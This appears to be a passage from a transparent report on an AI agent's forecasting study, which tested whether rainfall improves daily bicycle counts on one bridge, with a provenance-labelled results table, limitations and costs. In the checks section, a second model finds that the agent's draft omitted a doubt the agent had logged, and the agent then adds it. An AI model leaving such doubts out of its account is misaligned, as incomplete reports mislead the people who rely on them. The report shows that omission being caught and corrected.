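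The agent stored its plan on 2 November 2026. The surrounding program withheld the 2025 data until the agent had chosen a model. The plan included a second bridge, which the agent dropped because that bridge's counter had no data for 2025.

**Attempts and selection.** Author A started two runs. The first stopped before producing results because the weather website was down. In the second, the agent tried eight ways of adding rainfall, using data from 2021 to 2023. One crashed on missing values. On 2024 data, the other seven ranged from 6 bicycles a day worse than the baseline to 31 better. The agent chose the best version and tested only that one on 2025 data. The file attempts.csv lists all eight.

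The baseline is the city's published model, which uses the weekday, holidays and temperature. The agent retrained it on the same years and tuned neither model further.

**Results.**

| No. | Statement | Origin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without rainfall, the average error in 2025 was 212 bicycles a day | Computed | Run 2, results.json, entry test.base; script evaluate.py |
| 2 | With rainfall, it was 187 | Computed | Run 2, results.json, entry test.rain; same script |
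| 3 | The reduction was 25 (95% interval 11 to 39) | Computed | Run 2, results.json, entry test.difference; same script |
| 4 | An average of 2,140 bicycles a day crossed the bridge in 2025 | Retrieved | City traffic report for 2025, page 12, opened on 2 November 2026 |
| 5 | The gain is small compared with daily traffic | Inferred | Rows 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Rain reduces cycling in most cities | Recalled | No source opened; no result depends on it |

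**Novelty.** The agent searched two literature databases on 2 November 2026 and found no study of this bridge, but nobody has checked the search. The report does not claim a new method.

**Checks.** Software matched every number in rows 1 to 3 to its entry in the result file. A model from another developer compared the draft with the log and found that the draft omitted a doubt the agent had logged about whether measured rainfall was a fair input. The agent then added the first limitation below and the second sentence of the summary.

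**Limitations.**

- Measured rainfall is known only after the day is over. Forecasts contain errors, so the gain in practice would probably be less than 25 bicycles a day.
- The data cover one bridge and one test year. The gain may not extend to leisure routes, where people can more easily postpone a trip.
- Only one run finished, and another might have chosen a different way of adding rainfall.
- After context compaction, the agent could not recover why it had excluded nine days in 2023. This affects the training data for both models, so the errors in rows 1 and 2 might change if those days went back in.

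**Cost.** Model use cost 11.40 dollars, including 0.90 for the stopped run. The calculations took 0.6 hours on a laptop, including the crashed attempt.

The project archive contains the agent's instructions, the plan, both logs, the data, and the code with its tests, under an MIT licence. The command "make report" regenerates rows 1 to 3.
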